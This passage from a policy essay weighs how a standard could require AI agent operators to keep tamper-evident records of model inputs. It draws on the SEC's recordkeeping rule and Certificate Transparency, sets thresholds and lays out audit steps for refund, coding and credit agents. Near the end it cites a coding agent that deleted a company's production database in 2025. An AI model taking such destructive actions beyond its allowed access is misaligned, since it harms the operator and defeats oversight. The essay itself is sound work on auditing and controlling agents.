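Requiring operators to keep the openings for 12 months is harder to defend, because they might otherwise have deleted that data within a week. This seems reasonable for a refund, but if an agent reads medical letters to book appointments, a second store of those letters could do more harm than a missing audit trail. FINOS allows operators to keep no data at all where the risk of a leak outweighs the benefit of an audit. This part of the objection is valid, and it is the best reason not to require commitments for every action.

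A requirement could also burden small operators, who would have to capture every input, store salts safely, run a deletion schedule and answer auditors. Much of this work is the same for 50 refunds a month as for 50,000. Computing is only a small part of the burden, as the estimate shows, and the prototype of *Agent Flight Recorder* has only about 1,500 lines of Python. A shop that rents its agent can leave most of the work to the platform if the standard makes the platform responsible for it. A small firm that built its own agent has to do the work itself, so the objection holds for such firms until good free software exists. The standard could reasonably give them a later starting date.

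The last objection is lock-in, since a clause that names SHA-256 and one tree structure could remain in force long after better methods appear. A standard can keep its approved algorithms in a separate list and update that list more often. This solves the problem of an ageing hash function, but it doesn't help an operator that has a different kind of evidence, such as signed copies from the model's host. RFC 2119 advises using MUST sparingly, where programs need it to work together or where it prevents harm, and not to impose a method for its own sake. The result clause follows this advice more closely than the other two clauses that use MUST.

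### The SEC and write-once storage

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to deal with this kind of lock-in. It regulates broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. In 1997, with optical disks in mind, it adopted rules that let these firms keep their required records electronically, but only in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many").

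In October 2022, the SEC changed Rule 17a-4 to allow an alternative to WORM storage. A firm may still use WORM storage, but it may instead keep records in its ordinary business system if that system can re-create any original that is later modified or deleted. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), the system needs a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, including the identity of any person who made it.

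The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) reports that many firms ran their business on one system and maintained a write-once (WORM) archive only to satisfy the rule. Examiners usually asked for records from the business system too, because those were easier to search. They turned to the archive when they suspected someone had altered a record.

A store of openings could likewise become an archive that nobody looks at. It would still be useful when someone suspects an alteration, which is the case operators keep commitments for. But the experience suggests letting operators use the systems they already have, as long as those systems pass the same test.

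The SEC also rejected a looser rule. Trade associations had asked for a general duty to have "appropriate systems and controls", similar to a rule that the US commodities regulator adopted in 2017. The SEC replied that this lacked a "specific and testable outcome", whereas an examiner can test whether a system re-creates a deleted record. A standard for agents should be testable too. "Keep adequate records of inputs" is too vague to test, but an auditor can test the specimen clause by naming a refund and counting ten working days.

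The comparison doesn't hold for trust. A broker-dealer's own system writes the audit trail, and the rule doesn't require an outsider to hold evidence to check it against, so whoever controls the system could falsify the trail. The SEC can discourage this with examinations and penalties, but a customer who is owed 120 euros has neither. A clause for agents therefore needs the words "outside the operator's sole control", which the SEC's rule doesn't include.

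The SEC's alternative also covers only finished records. A firm that updates its list of trades all day needs an audit trail for the daily record, not for each intermediate version. With an agent, an intermediate version is often the one that matters. If the retailer's order database had kept an audit trail, it would have shown that the note read "opened" at 14:07 on 3 November and "sealed" a week later. That would have done much to settle the dispute, but it would not have shown that the agent read the note.

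### Certificate Transparency and the browsers

Certificate Transparency suggests how a strict requirement can spread. In 2011, a certificate authority, one of the companies that issue certificates to websites, wrongly issued a certificate for Google's domains, and attackers used it against internet users in Iran. The logging system that followed became a standard in 2013. Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, describe how Google's Chrome browser made it compulsory in stages:

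1. From early 2015, Chrome displayed a company's verified name beside the web address only if the site's certificate was in the logs.
2. Chrome required logging from individual authorities that had issued certificates wrongly.
3. From September 2017, websites could ask Chrome to enforce logging for them.
4. From late July 2018, Chrome required logging for every certificate issued after 30 April of that year.

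The Chrome team planned the last stage for October 2017, but Sleevi (2017), in *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*, announced a six-month delay after talks with certificate authorities, other browser makers and businesses. Firefox did not enforce logging on desktop computers until February 2025, with version 135, and Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026) reports that version 145 extended it to Android. The whole process took about twelve years.

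Stark and colleagues found that the change caused few errors for users, and that more than 60 percent of encrypted web traffic supported it by 2018. They credit the staged introduction, the freedom of browsers to set the details, and the ability of a fairly small number of certificate authorities to do the work for millions of websites. The equivalent for agents would be to place the duty on the companies that host models and make agent software. A standard could apply first to operators that want a quality mark, then to those that have failed an audit, and later to everyone else.

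The analogy is weakest on enforcement. According to Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome blocks the connection if a publicly trusted certificate arrives without proof of logging. No party to a refund plays the browser's role. The customer will not refuse a 480-euro refund because the log entry lacks a root. The payment provider could reject payments that lack a root, as in the design described earlier, but it would lose business to providers that accepted them.

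The logs also work because certificates are public. A company can search the logs for certificates issued for its own domain that it never ordered. Nobody can search input commitments this way, and a root computed over eight blank pages would pass any automatic check.

Certificate Transparency's guarantees are modest even though its data is public. Keeler (2025), in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, largely accepts the criticism that the design is complicated for the relatively weak security it provides. Firefox checks only the logs' signatures, not the Merkle trees. Automatic enforcement for agents could therefore ensure that a commitment exists, but somebody would still have to open a sample of commitments to find out whether they are useful.

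### Setting a threshold

The privacy objection and the burden on small firms are both reasons to require commitments only for consequential actions. A carelessly worded threshold is easy to evade. If the threshold were 100 euros per payment, the retailer could avoid the requirement by splitting 480 euros into five payments of 96 euros, so the threshold should apply to the whole claim. It should also be based on the amount at stake rather than the amount paid, because refusing a refund moves no money but may harm the customer more than reducing it.

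The software has to classify each action before the agent takes it, and it can do this quickly. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, reports that a program for judging agents' proposed actions against a policy decided in less than ten microseconds. But classification is difficult because a harmless action can have consequences later. When an agent saves a memory note after a friendly conversation, no money is at stake, but the note may influence a large refund six months later. The commitment for that refund would fix the note's text but not the conversation it came from.

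Hashing takes little computation, so the threshold is more useful for deciding how long to keep openings than for deciding whether to make commitments. An operator could commit to the inputs of every action, keep the openings for actions above the threshold for 12 months, and delete the rest after 30 days. Some evidence would then still be available for most complaints about the origin of a recent note, and the operator would not have to store every conversation for a year.

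The options also combine well. A standard could require the result above the threshold and name commitments as one sure way to achieve it:

> For any action above the threshold, the operator MUST be able to show an auditor, within 10 working days, every input the model received and evidence that nobody has changed those inputs since. The operator MUST NOT have sole control of that evidence. A salted commitment and its openings meet these requirements if an outside service registered the commitment before the action.

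For actions below the threshold, commitments would remain a SHOULD. This seems better than any of the four clauses alone because it gives operators a method they know will pass, lets them use others, and doesn't depend on an unfinished format. The main drawback is that auditors have to judge unfamiliar methods when operators choose their own.

The clause should be paired with another that deals with missing records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes that each deployment name a second writer, such as a payment gateway, for every class of consequential action and regularly compare that writer's records with the agent's. Without this comparison, an operator could leave actions out of the log and still comply with the first clause.

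### Three agents

The options have different effects on a refund agent, a coding agent that works in a sandbox (an environment that prevents it from changing anything outside), and an agent that scores credit applications.

| | Refund agent | Coding agent in a sandbox | Credit-scoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require for every action | covers every refund, even one of 5 euros | covers every file read and test run, perhaps hundreds per task | covers every application |
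| Recommend | the retailer may decline, and the customer loses the evidence | most operators would decline, with little harm | the lender may decline, and refused applicants lose the evidence |
| Require above a threshold | covers claims above 100 euros, paid or refused | applies when a change leaves the sandbox | covers every application |
| Require the result | commitments or an independent archive would do | version control already supplies part of the evidence | commitments or an independent archive would do |

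An auditor testing compliance must first define what counts as a pass. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* lists four things to settle before reading any record: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

For the refund agent, the claim might be that the retailer committed to all inputs for every paid refund on a claim above 100 euros in November 2026, and did so before the money moved. The auditor would then:

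1. obtain the list of November refunds from the payment provider, which is the second writer;
2. match each payment on a claim above 100 euros with a log entry that contains a root;
3. compare the time at which the transparency service registered the root with the time of the payment;
4. choose refunds at random and have the retailer open all their inputs.

One payment without a root disproves the claim. If the auditor finds no faults in a sample, that only limits how common faults can be. To check refusals, the auditor needs another source, such as the numbered customer receipts suggested earlier.

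If the standard only recommended commitments, the auditor could ask why a root is missing but could not report a failure. Under the result clause, the auditor would name some refunds, wait for the retailer to produce the inputs, and then have to examine the evidence behind them. That evidence might be a tree of commitments for one retailer and a third party's archive for another.

The coding agent needs much less. If it breaks something, the operator can discard the sandbox, and a person reads each change before it enters the product. For software development with code review, FINOS recommends its tier without data retention. Requiring commitments for every action would produce a lot of data for little benefit. A task with 300 steps and 100 kilobytes of context per step leaves 30 megabytes of openings, most of it repeated text. Git, the usual system for tracking versions of code, already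 provides part of the evidence because it identifies each version by a hash that covers all its files. However, many projects still use SHA-1, for which researchers have found collisions.

The auditor should therefore test the boundary first, by trying to reach the production database and the internet from inside the sandbox. If either attempt succeeds, the agent's actions may be irreversible and the threshold applies to them. The auditor also gets a list from the code-hosting service of the changes that entered the product, and checks that a person approved each of the agent's changes beforehand. For changes above the threshold, such as one to the payment system, the operator also has to open the inputs. *Agent Flight Recorder* cites a coding agent that deleted a company's production database in 2025. An agent with such access belongs above any sensible threshold, even if its operator regards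 it as a development tool.

For the credit-scoring agent, the threshold clause and the universal requirement have the same effect, because every decision affects a person's access to credit. A recommendation would be a poor choice because refused applicants have the most to gain from the evidence but cannot influence whether the lender keeps it. The EU AI Act does not expressly require a record of each input to such decisions. FINOS puts high-risk financial transactions in its highest tier and considers its two lowest tiers insufficient for high-risk systems under the Act.

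A credit bureau, which supplies lenders with people's payment histories, can serve as the second writer if it records every enquiry. The auditor matches the bureau's list against the lender's log, which covers both accepted and refused applicants. The lender then opens the inputs for a random sample from both groups, and the auditor compares the bureau's reply in each tree with the bureau's own copy.

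If the lender also claims that its agent never sees an applicant's nationality, a single opened input that states one disproves the claim. A sample in which no input states a nationality cannot prove the claim without the model host's own record of the requests it received.
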